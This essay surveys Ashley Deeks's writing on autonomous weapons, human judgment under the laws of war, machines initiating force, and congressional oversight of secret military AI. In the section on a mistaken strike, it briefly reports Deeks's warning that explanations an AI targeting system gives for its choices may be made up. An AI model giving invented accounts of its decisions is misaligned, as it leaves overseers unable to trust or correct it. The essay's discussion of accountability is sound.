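# Ashley Deeks on autonomous weapons, human judgment and the laws of war

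## Who Deeks is and what the dispute over autonomous weapons is about

Ashley Deeks is an American lawyer who teaches international and national security law at the University of Virginia. She writes about what happens to the laws of war and to control over governments when armed forces and intelligence agencies hand part of their work to AI. The best-known part of that subject is autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Governments and campaigners disagree about whether to ban such weapons, restrict them, or leave them to existing law.

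Deeks spent ten years in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, whose lawyers advise American diplomats on international law, according to her biography in the Miller Center's *The Double Black Box*. For part of that time she was the legal adviser at the US embassy in Baghdad, while Iraqis were negotiating their constitution. She also served in that office as assistant legal adviser for political-military affairs, according to her author page at the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross). In 2021 and 2022 she worked in the White House as an associate counsel to President Biden and as deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council. She is also a contributing editor of Lawfare, a website on national security law. Her government experience shows in her writing, which tends to start from what officials could plausibly be brought to do. She said in an interview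 that she was trying to write a book with "some traction in reality" (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025, *The Double Black Box*).

Her main texts on military AI, in the order in which they appeared:

- *Predicting Enemies* (2018), an article on what armies might learn from the algorithms that courts and police use to forecast who is dangerous.
- *Detaining by algorithm* (2019), a post for the ICRC's blog on the use of such forecasts in wartime detention.
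- *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?*, a post for the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the West Point military academy.
- *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, a book chapter that Deeks (2020), in *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, first circulated as a paper and published in 2022, on how programmers and lawyers might build algorithms informed by the law.
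- *The Hurdles to International Regulation of AI Tools*, another Lieber Institute post, on the prospects for new rules between states.
- *The Double Black Box* (2025), a book on AI whose workings are hard to understand, used inside government activity that is secret.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support tools

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends warships against missiles, is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm, and the gun then finds and shoots at them by itself. About forty militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, Michael Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* in March 2026. Horowitz is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on these weapons.

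A decision-support tool predicts, ranks or recommends, and formally leaves the decision to a person. One example is the Maven Smart System, which American commanders use. It gathers classified and public information about the enemy's forces on a dashboard and may also suggest courses of action, but someone must act on a suggestion before any force is used.

Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend on whether one function is switched on. In UVA Law's 2019 podcast *Killer Robots and the Algorithms of War*, Deeks described South Korean systems near the border with the North that could detect targets and fire on them by themselves, but the army had left the firing function off. Other weapons fall into a middle category. For example, a pilot who sees signs of an enemy radar can launch a missile that flies some distance, turns on its own seeker and destroys whatever radar it finds. The Pentagon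 counts this missile as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, although nobody supervises it after launch.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, would widen the term to include software that merges sensor feeds, picks targets and determines when to strike, whatever drone or missile carries out the strike. Under that definition, some of what armies now buy as decision support would count as a weapon. The definition matters because the main US policy covers only weapons.

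### Three duties in one strike

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how armies fight. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns three of its duties, and an imagined strike shows what each one requires.

Suppose an army learns that a militia is storing rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town, next door to a bicycle repair shop. The duty of distinction allows attacks only on military targets, so the commander needs good grounds for believing the rockets are there, and even then may not target the shop or its customers. Bombing the warehouse would probably kill people in the shop. Under the rule of proportionality, the attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the commander expects is excessive compared with the military gain. Forty rockets that the militia means to fire tonight count for more than two broken ones, but the law has no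 formula for weighing rockets against lives. The duty of precautions requires whatever care is feasible before and during the attack, such as watching the street for another hour, waiting until the shop has closed, choosing a smaller bomb, or calling off the strike if children wander into the yard.

Now suppose the army sends a drone that circles over the town and attacks any rocket launcher its software recognises. The duties are the same, but the commander weighs everything before launch, perhaps an hour before the attack, and nobody is looking when the children reach the yard. Much of the dispute is about whether judgment exercised that early is enough, and whether software could make up for the lack of human judgment later.

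### Human control and human judgment

Many states and campaign groups want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but they disagree on what makes control meaningful. A person might have to approve every attack, or watch and be able to intervene, or only understand the weapon and its surroundings before launching it.

American policy uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It appears in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal rulebook on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgment. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, called this January 2023 version the first major update.

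"Control" suggests that someone directs the weapon while it operates, whereas a commander can finish exercising judgment before launch. Defenders of the American wording regard this as its merit. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argued that talk of a human "in the loop" implies continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons lack, since nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight. Critics object to the word "appropriate" because it doesn't specify how much judgment is required. Human Rights Watch (2023), a leading supporter of a ban, objected that the Pentagon had carried the sentence over from 2012 and missed the chance to clarify it. Both sides are right about the text. The phrase is loose enough to cover both a ship's gun and a roaming drone, so it gives an officer little guidance about where the limit lies. America's partners don't all use it either. An article on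 The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three policy formulations among the countries that fight alongside Australia.

The directive's firmer requirements concern process. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, and the people who will use it must have training and doctrine. Those who authorise or operate the weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, according to the Department of Defense's summary. The 2023 version also set up a working group to support reviews by senior officials, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

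It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It allows sales abroad, subject to the usual export approvals, but Human Rights Watch pointed out that the United States no longer has exclusive control of a weapon once it is sold. It does not cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exemption is wide enough to include most decision-support software. Horowitz cautioned Schneider that the document regulates how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while separate policy on the use of force, tied to treaty obligations, determines whether a human makes a real decision in battle.

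### What happened to the requirement in 2026

On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy memo that promised to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Two months later, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment, which would be a large change. But the organisation quoted no passage removing the requirement, and pointed instead to the priority the memo gives to fast adoption.

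Later documents, however, indicate that the January memo did not strike the sentence from the directive. In late March the Congressional Research Service still listed January 2023 as the date of the most recent update. On June 5 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. That order makes sense only if the directive was still in force. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the human-judgment requirement as already established in the directive. Human Rights Watch could still be right about practice, because officials under orders to move fast can read a word like "appropriate" more loosely without anyone amending the directive.

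The 90 days ran out in early September. In late July, Tan (2026) treated the update as still to come in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and no new text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version without releasing it. Until a new version is public, the 2023 wording is the latest that outsiders can hold the Pentagon to.

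A new directive could satisfy the White House memorandum with or without the phrase about human judgment. The memorandum's paragraph on the directive calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and does not mention human judgment. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed.

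Some senators want to put the standard for human judgment into law rather than leave it to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished marking up in June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The word "appropriate" would be no clearer in a statute, but the Secretary of War, who can rewrite a directive, could not change the statute without Congress.

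### What Deeks expected to come first

Deeks thinks autonomous weapons are an important question but get too much of the attention. She said in the interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues that they take up "a lot of the oxygen in the room", and she wanted her book to look at other tools too. She had made the same complaint in 2019, when she told the UVA Law podcast that killer robots were "quite some way" off and that armies would reach many other uses of machine learning first.

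In the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), a summary of her chapter, she was more specific about what would come sooner. An algorithm might predict a person's legal status, identify someone whose stance with a weapon looks hostile, or estimate whether a planned strike would meet the test of proportionality. A military lawyer would then use the prediction in applying the law. She expected these uses before autonomous weapons, but that does not make the weapons less grave. Asked in 2025 which uses of AI worried her most, she began with tools that can kill people or lead to their detention. She also expected machines to act by themselves in some areas, and chose cyber operations as a case study partly because her research suggested that autonomous tools would appear there first.

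A tool that only advises can still get the wrong person killed. In a 2019 podcast, Deeks raised the danger of automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's recommendation when one should question it. Horowitz similarly told Schneider that he worries less about a rogue swarm of drones than about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust their dashboards too much.

Deeks's 2022 expectation that militaries would use decision-support software sooner than autonomous weapons has held up well on decision support. Maven serves the headquarters that run American operations across whole regions of the world. The Phalanx, an autonomous weapon, was at sea decades before this software, so "sooner" can only refer to the killer robots of the public debate, machines that move among people and choose whom to attack. Those have not become ordinary equipment, though they are closer to it. Because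 Russian jamming kept cutting the link between Ukrainian pilots and their drones, some Ukrainian weapons can now carry on alone over the last kilometre and strike a target that matches a stored library. Recognising a tank is a much narrower task than judging whether a man in a doorway is a fighter, or whether the strike is worth the harm to his neighbours.

The Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare. A memo of November 30, reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets October 1, 2027 as the deadline for the new headquarters to reach initial capability. The mission statement gives the command the lead in "autonomous warfare", but the command is to build "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers and at low cost. These need not be autonomous, since an unmanned aircraft may still have a pilot on the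 ground who picks every target.

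## Whether a machine can be made to follow the laws of war

Deeks does not expect programmers to write the law of armed conflict into a machine that then applies it alone. In the Lieber Institute summary of her chapter, she says it is very difficult to turn abstract, context-dependent legal concepts into code. She proposes instead that lawyers help shape the software before anyone uses it, that the software make a prediction, and that a lawyer then apply the law, taking that prediction into account. She calls this sequence "law-algorithm-law".

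Deeks has two civilian precedents in mind. The first is TurboTax, an American tax-filing program that calculates what a user owes and whose legal conclusions she considers reliable. The second is software that scores how dangerous a defendant is, which American judges consult before deciding on bail, parole or a sentence. The courtroom is the closer model for war because the judge still decides. Tax software also contains more judgment than its users notice. Harry Surden, who moderated a panel on law and algorithms at Stanford in 2013, pointed out that TurboTax embeds many design decisions that the tax authority accepts more or less without question, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). But an army cannot correct a wrong strike the way a tax office can refund a wrong bill.

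### What the software would predict

Deeks expects armies to want predictions about legal status, hostile poses and proportionality. Some of these predictions can settle much more of the legal question than others.

Deeks's fullest example, which is close to the question of legal status, is deciding whether a person can be detained as an "imperative threat to security". This is roughly the test for holding a civilian in wartime without a criminal charge. The software might consider the person's known hostile acts, age, past detentions, links to armed groups, past employment, tribal relationships and communications networks. Programmers would then train it on past cases that include those features.

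Each item on that list involves a choice. A past detention is evidence only if it was sound, and an army that once arrested the wrong man would count its mistake against him the next time. Tribal relationships show whom a man knows, not what he has done. The past cases also need labels, which come from somebody's earlier decisions. Software trained on them may learn whom the army used to detain rather than who was dangerous.

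A program that recognises hostile poses would need many pictures of armed people, each labelled hostile or not. The people labelling them must decide how to classify a shepherd with a rifle or a wedding guest firing into the air. Even judging a pose correctly would not establish whether someone is a lawful target, since a soldier asleep in a barracks is one and a shopkeeper pointing a gun at a burglar is not.

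Proportionality is the hardest rule to write into code. Given data on a building and its occupants, software could estimate how many people a bomb would kill at a given hour. The military gain is harder to estimate because it depends on the commander's plan and on what the enemy does next. The law also has no formula for weighing the two, so a programmer who sets a limit of two civilian deaths per rocket launcher is making a legal ruling that isn't in any treaty. Data from past strikes could provide a limit only if someone had first decided which of those strikes were lawful.

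### The first steps she proposes

Deeks's process has three phases. Coders and lawyers first identify the legal rules for the type of operation and the facts that matter most under them. Programmers then work with lawyers and military operators to build those facts into the software and train it. She suggests programming it narrowly and having it show only high-confidence recommendations. Finally, the software gives a prediction about a person or object with a confidence level, and military lawyers assess whether the legal test is met and advise the commander.

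A program's confidence level can mislead. Suppose 100 fighters live among 9,900 civilians, and a program correctly flags 95 per cent of the fighters but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. It will flag 95 fighters and 495 civilians, so only about one flagged person in six is a fighter. An officer told that the program is "95 per cent accurate" could easily believe that most of them are. A stricter threshold would flag fewer civilians but miss more fighters. The law of armed conflict sets no percentage at which a person becomes a lawful target, so somebody has to choose one or refuse to select targets by percentage.

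Deeks expects the work of programming the law into a machine to have benefits of its own. Officials who must tell a programmer which facts count would have to agree on which law applies, and agencies outside the Pentagon might get a say because the work happens before an operation starts. An army could more easily reconstruct and audit its decisions afterwards. It might also have to explain what drives the decisions it makes without computers.

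She acknowledges that the software needs a lot of good data, protection from hackers and frequent retesting, and that finding the right features will take trial and error. She calls keeping lawyers in the loop the most prudent course "at least until war becomes 'hyperwar'", meaning fighting too fast for people to follow. That condition limits the scheme, because its last safeguard is a lawyer with time to read a prediction before anyone acts on it, and an autonomous weapon leaves no such time between recognising a target and attacking it.

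### The speeding-ticket experiment

When Rozenshtein and colleagues interviewed Deeks in July 2025, she supported her doubts about autonomous weapons with an experiment on something much simpler than war. Lisa Shay and three co-authors had asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit. They presented the results in 2013 as *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

The programmers were computer science students at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each received the same speed data from a commuter's Toyota Prius and a file of the speed limits along the route. Working separately, they had two weeks to write programs that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Some programs issued no tickets for the hour-long drive, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish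 liability?*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics.

Accounts of the instructions differ. Deeks recalled that one group had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and another a carefully written specification. In a passage of the paper quoted by Ars Technica, the first group also implemented the letter of the law, but the second worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and the third received a spoken briefing on that specification as well. The passage mentions no group working from the law's intent. This matters because if the researchers told some students to be lenient, part of the gap in tickets came from the instructions and not from the students' own readings of the rule.

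Much of the gap came from different definitions of a single offence. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second and the driver stays three miles an hour over the limit for three minutes. A program that counts each reading as a violation issues 180 tickets. One that counts the whole stretch as a single violation issues one, and one that allows a margin of five miles an hour, as many police officers do, issues none. Deeks mentioned other choices, such as whether two offences a few miles apart count separately and whether the weather matters. Hills were a further complication, because the car sometimes drifted above the limit even with cruise control set to it.

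Robohub reported that when the students were asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other said she would if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

Applying the laws of war would be harder than the experiment's task in one respect. The students knew the car's speed exactly, whereas a targeting system has to work out who is standing in the street before any legal question arises. But the students had no legal training and did not consult one another. An army could write one specification, have its lawyers argue over it and test the result, which is close to what the researchers recommended and to Deeks's own first phase. The experiment also compared the programs with one another and not with police officers, who differ among themselves too. It is good evidence that even a plain rule leaves gaps that coders fill without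 noticing, but much weaker evidence that nobody could fill them well.

### Rozenshtein's self-driving car

The students wrote their rules by hand, but much of today's target-recognition software learns from labelled examples. That method would remove some of the problems in the experiment. A program trained on tickets that real officers had written would pick up their habit of ignoring small excesses, without anyone having to decide how small. People would still have to choose which tickets to use and how sure the program must be before it acts. Such choices would also be harder to find, because a lawyer can object to the line in a handwritten program that sets the margin, but a trained network has no such line.

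Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Deeks, argued for learning systems. He said a government lawyer might well prefer software to "Bob", a human targeter whose thoughts nobody can inspect either. Predictions that AI could not do some vague or difficult task have often been wrong, he argued. Self-driving cars once looked impossible, and he said Waymo's were at least ten times safer than human drivers. With enough data on targeting, an army might train a model to match human targeters and then keep improving it. He added that caution also harms people, since the alternative to a self-driving car is a human driver.

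Deeks replied that this was largely the US government's argument against a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The argument is that machines might obey the law better than soldiers and kill fewer civilians, because they do not get tired and have not just seen a friend die. She called that position "a reasonable one" but said "we don't know whether the systems could in fact get to that point". She then described the speeding experiment and concluded that, as she understood how these systems are built, it would be "very hard" to use an autonomous system and be confident that it complied with the law of armed conflict. She added that "we should never say never", and that geofencing, which confines a weapon to a set area, might give its users more confidence that no civilians were inside. She also agreed that making such systems comply better with the law was a good goal.

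Her reply does not quite answer his example, because Rozenshtein had proposed a system that learns from data and she responded with one whose rules people wrote. The warnings about data and hacking in her 2022 summary are the start of a better answer. A car company can drive the same streets millions of times, and when a car crashes, people know. An army that bombs a house may never learn who was inside, so a mistake can enter the training data as a success. An enemy also has every reason to study a targeting system and deceive it, whereas pedestrians do not usually disguise themselves to fool a car. The analogy works better in narrow settings. A ship's gun firing at incoming missiles, for example, meets a limited range of objects, over water, and its makers can test it against most of them.

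### Whether the law requires a human to judge

Even if Rozenshtein turned out to be right and a machine made fewer unlawful attacks than trained soldiers do, lawyers would still disagree about whether an army could let the machine choose targets by itself.

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that a machine could be made to follow the laws of war. He examines Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies the duty of precautions. He reads the article as requiring an attacker to complete an analysis, but not as requiring a human to do it. He thinks a machine may one day do the analysis as well as a person or better. He adds that the states discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have never acknowledged that the law requires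 human involvement in selecting and attacking targets. Their views also vary too widely to support a claim that the law already prohibits such weapons.

The ICRC takes the opposite view in a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes. It says the rules require "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that any AI used in an attack must leave combatants able to make them. It applies this to decision-support tools as well as weapons. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target on a computer's list would take part in the decision but might still not meet that standard. Some campaign groups go further and regard any use of an autonomous weapon as unlawful because no human makes the choice.

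Jensen's point about states is strong, because a rule that governments openly dispute is hard to call settled law. But the lack of an agreed ban does not show that a machine can perform the analysis he describes, which he presents as a possibility for the future. The British government, which he also cites, said that a weapon may not be used if it cannot meet existing legal standards, whether a person or a machine chooses the target.

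His argument is also narrower than the claim that only results matter. Proportionality concerns the harm an attacker expects before the attack, so a count of the dead cannot settle whether an attack was lawful. Even if a machine killed fewer civilians over a year than soldiers would have, any attack in which the expected harm was plainly excessive would still be unlawful. Fewer deaths would be an excellent reason to want the machine, but they would not prove that it had weighed expected civilian harm against military advantage in each case.

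Deeks stands between the two camps. She calls it prudent to keep lawyers in the loop, but this is practical advice and does not commit her to the view that the law requires a human decision. In 2025 she judged an autonomous system by whether its users could be confident that it complied with the law, a standard Jensen could accept. Her doubts about whether users can reach that confidence bring her close to the ICRC in practice. If the technology improved, good enough evidence of compliance could remove her objection, but the ICRC would still object for as long as the system left combatants unable to judge for themselves. A Pentagon rule calling for appropriate human judgment does not settle what the law requires, because policy can require more than the law does.

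### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Its operators had sent it towards that station, and on the last stretch it reportedly selected its own target, using software trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching a tank, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

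The claim that the drones were autonomous rests on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their reasons. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones also contained a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were unencrypted, and the experts said they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. The code is the most important evidence, because a drone without an antenna could be following a fixed route. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, but this doesn't show what they were doing. The wreckage that reporters saw came from two other drones, and the fatal one does not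 appear in the New York Times article. The account is plausible and detailed, but nearly all of it comes from one side in the war.

Deeks's texts predate the strike, so this paragraph extends her reasoning to it. If the account is right, people chose the petrol station before take-off, and the duty of distinction applied to that choice. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It can become a lawful target if, for instance, it fuels military vehicles and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Neither The Insider nor Meduza reports any military use of this one. If there was none, the people who picked the station broke the rule, and better software would not have helped. The recognition program had a separate weakness, because the label "propane tank" doesn't establish an object's legal status. The same tank may stand behind a barracks or a bakery. In Deeks's sequence,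 a lawyer takes the software's prediction and assesses whether the object meets the legal test. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could do this once the software had picked a tank.

Proportionality would have required estimating who was likely to be near the station and what a propane explosion would do to them, then weighing that harm against the value of destroying the tanks. Nothing in the reports suggests that the drone could do this. Its operators might have done it before launch, but they could not revise their assessment when people arrived.

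The drone's collision with a building in its way is mainly a matter of precautions. Missing a target is not in itself a violation, and ordinary shells often miss. But an attacker must take feasible care in choosing a weapon, and this was an experimental system sent into a city with no means of calling it off. The Russian army had reportedly been testing such drones on Zaporizhzhia since May. The legal question is what its commanders knew by July about how well the drones steered between buildings, and whether they had a more reliable weapon or a safer moment available. The three people apparently died because the drone steered badly, so they might have been killed even if its program had recognised propane tanks perfectly.

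Geofencing, the limit Deeks suggested in 2025, would have done little to protect civilians here. Keeping a weapon inside a set area protects only those outside it, and a boundary around a city petrol station includes customers, staff and passers-by.

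## Who authorises a machine's use of force and who answers for it

People started the war in Ukraine years before the drone exploded in Zaporizhzhia, but Deeks has also written about machines that might start a war. Starting a war falls under a separate body of law, found mainly in the UN Charter, which governs whether one state may use force against another at all. A state may do so in self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many governments and scholars would also allow it when an attack is about to occur.

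### Two robots on a border

*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) quotes a scenario from a New York Times blog in which Estonian and Russian soldiers are patrolling their border, each patrol with a tracked robot armed with a machine gun. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot's software classifies the shots as an attack, and in less than a second both robots are firing at people. A dozen soldiers are dead or injured before anyone has given an order.

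The blog post was mostly about weapons in wars already under way. Deeks noticed that its opening raised a different problem, because the two countries were at peace when the soldier tripped. Whoever set the robot's threshold for an "attack", perhaps an engineer adjusting a number, may have made the decision that led to war.

Armies already let junior soldiers make some decisions to use force. A young conscript may shoot back without asking his government first when someone fires at his patrol. But he might see the Estonian lying in the snow and hold his fire, or hear his sergeant shouting at him to stop. If he made a mistake, it would be one man's mistake, whereas every robot running the same software could repeat it along the whole border.

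### Handing over a leader's decision

Deeks returned to the problem in a short 2024 article, *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, which she discussed in UVA Law's Q&A *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. She argues that hypersonic missiles leave leaders very little time to respond, and that a cyber attack may be over before anyone notices it. A government that fears losing its defences while it deliberates will want a system that responds automatically. The last human decision is then to switch the system on, which someone may do months earlier without knowing who will attack or why. If the power to respond belongs to the president, the president has in effect delegated it to a machine.

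Presidents have delegated such powers to people before. Eisenhower authorised seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the military carry out offensive cyber operations without seeking their approval each time. Deeks warns that such delegation can weaken civilian command, that the delegate may not do what the president would have wanted, and that outsiders may be unable to tell who decided. Her longer article, *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, found that Congress and even presidents do not always know which delegations exist.

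Deeks gives two examples of decisions to use force that a leader might hand to a machine. A nuclear command system could determine without human input that an attack was imminent and launch. A cyber system could respond to an attack on a military base by activating software already planted in the attacker's networks, causing physical damage. She asks Congress to pass laws that guarantee strong oversight of AI in the resort to force, and she asks other governments to check whether their constitutions allow a leader to hand that decision to a machine.

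One could object that a machine is not a delegate, unlike a general with Eisenhower's authority, who could refuse to launch and could be court-martialled for launching without cause. A president who switches on an automatic defence has arguably made the decision personally, on a condition, much like an officer who lays a mine. That description leaves no doubt about who is to blame. It fits a tripwire well, but it fits less well as the software has more to judge, because a president who approves a system that estimates whether an attack is "imminent" has not decided what counts as imminent on the day.

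Congress can also delegate, as it did in a 2018 statute that authorised the military to respond in cyberspace to sustained campaigns of attack by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, once the president and the defence secretary determine that such a campaign exists. Deeks (2020) recounts in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* that the secretary must report to the defence committees within 48 hours of an operation. An exchange between automatic systems could become a war within that time. Deeks notes that legislators find it hard to vote against the troops once a country is fighting.

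### The smallest response that works

Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, distinguished software that informs a decision to use force from software that makes it. They found it hard to imagine a government letting a computer take the final decision to go to war, but thought cyber defence might be an exception because people may be too slow. Two automatic defences could then put their countries into an armed conflict without either government immediately knowing. A third country could deliberately provoke such a conflict by routing an attack through a neighbour's power grid, so that the victim's software struck back at the neighbour.

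Their remedy is to program any automatic response to do the least that will halt the attack, and to sound an alarm so that a person can evaluate the situation. Political and military leaders would decide on anything more. On the Estonian border, this rule would have saved lives if the software could detect that the shooting had stopped, because no force is needed to halt an accident that is already over.

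Software that only informs can still take over much of the decision. Suppose one program estimates a neighbour's intentions from its troop movements, a second uses that estimate to predict an attack, and a third recommends a response. A small bias in the first may grow at each step, and the president sees only a figure such as "90 per cent". Such programs also have little data to learn from, because there have been few recognised armed attacks since 1945. A president who then signs the order is formally in control but may have done little of the reasoning. Requiring "meaningful human control" would not settle whether that is enough. Deeks and colleagues found the phrase too vague to help, because its proposed elements, such as the person's role and the information available, are open to different interpretations.

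### Where the legal decisions move

In most operations a military lawyer advises on a target or a detention in the field, with nobody from the State or Justice Department present. Deeks's 2020 Lieber Institute post, *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?*, argued that autonomy could shift these decisions back towards Washington. The legal work would be done before an operation, so diplomats would have time to ask for a say, and they would have reason to because they will have to defend the software to allies. Lawyers from several departments similarly helped decide which Guantanamo prisoners to keep holding after the Supreme Court let the prisoners challenge their detention. Deeks expected the military to resist sharing its authority.

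By 2025 she sounded less hopeful. She told Rozenshtein and colleagues that she doubted lawyers were involved when agencies began designing a system, especially as agencies buy many of their tools from companies. Lawyers who arrive after the purchase would be on "cleanup duty". She also expected power to shift towards the Pentagon and the CIA and away from State, Justice and the Treasury, though she called this a hypothesis for which she had no direct evidence. Both predictions could come true if legal decisions move from the field to the Pentagon but no further.

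### One mistaken strike

Suppose software scanning drone footage marks a farmhouse as a missile store, and an officer approves the strike half a minute later. The bomb kills a family, and there were no missiles. Anyone who investigates will face what Deeks calls a double black box. The outer box is secrecy, since the footage, the target list and perhaps the strike itself are classified. The inner box is the software, because even its designers may be unable to explain why it marked that house.

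Congress might first hear of the deaths from a journalist. Its committees could demand a secret briefing and learn which unit dropped the bomb and when, but they might not learn that software had proposed the target. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, writes that legislators will not necessarily know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how autonomous it was, or what part it played in harming civilians. They may therefore not know which incidents deserve an investigation. The rules can also be hard for Congress to obtain. It struggled for months to see the classified policy on who approves offensive cyber operations, according to Deeks's 2020 article.

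A court would probably find out least, because it has to wait for someone to sue and the family's relatives may not know that software was involved. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports that Deeks told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University in 2026 that judges also defer heavily to the government on national security. She puts little hope in the courts but sees some indirect uses for them, although these would not tell the relatives why the house was hit. The secret court that approves intelligence surveillance could question officials who rely on AI to show probable cause. A judge hearing an ordinary case about benefits might reject "I don't know" as an explanation of an algorithm's decision, and so push developers towards software whose decisions can be explained.

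A government lawyer with the right clearance could see the most. The lawyer could read the log, check the program's confidence level, and ask the officer what else he looked at in those thirty seconds. But clearances cover only what a person needs to know, so a Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets cannot look into a counter-terrorism strike. Deeks also expects lawyers to have trouble tracing the data that trained a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Even if they succeed, no single part of the system's network holds the reason for its choice. Deeks warned in the 2025 interview that any reason the system gives may be made up.

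Rozenshtein pointed out that people also invent reasons, sometimes without knowing it. Deeks answered that Congress can summon a cabinet secretary and keep asking questions until the answers make sense. That works for the official who bought the software or approved its use, but less well for the officer, whose honest answer may be that the screen marked the house as a missile store.

### A statute modelled on covert action

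Deeks's main remedy borrows from the law on covert action, which requires the American president to formally approve an operation and the government to inform Congress. Under her proposal, the president would also have to approve very high-risk uses of national security AI after hearing from several agencies and their lawyers, notify Congress of each approval, and keep it informed. The book's version, as Patel describes it, also includes a notice requirement like the one in the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending forces into hostilities. That version would also ban AI from nuclear command and control and create a joint congressional committee on AI.

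Under this statute, a president would have had to approve sending the armed robots to the tense border, and diplomats could have objected. If shooting had started anyway, Congress would have known whom to question. The statute would do less for the village, because nobody would have had to tell Congress that the program existed unless Congress counted targeting software as "very high-risk".

Rozenshtein objected that Deeks's proposals would open the secrecy box but not the AI box. An official could still tell a committee that nobody knows why the system chose a target but that its error rate is low. Deeks conceded that her proposals would probably not open the AI box directly, but thought they could help indirectly. Officials who expect to be asked why a system chose one target over another have a reason to demand systems that give explanations. Congress could also withhold funding from a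 system that had bombed villages by mistake until it was accurate enough.

The second answer is better, because legislators can count mistakes without understanding the software, but it depends on the military finding out whom it killed and telling Congress. The first answer is open to the problem Deeks warns about, invented explanations, since a committee that rewards officials for having an explanation may get one that is plausible but false.

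Patel, who co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, welcomed reporting to Congress but doubted that the rules for covert action and war powers are a suitable model, because they assume separate, identifiable actions. Software that helps run a battlefield may be on all day and produce thousands of outputs, so Congress would have to specify which ones it wants reported. She also asked whether members and their staff could evaluate the reports.

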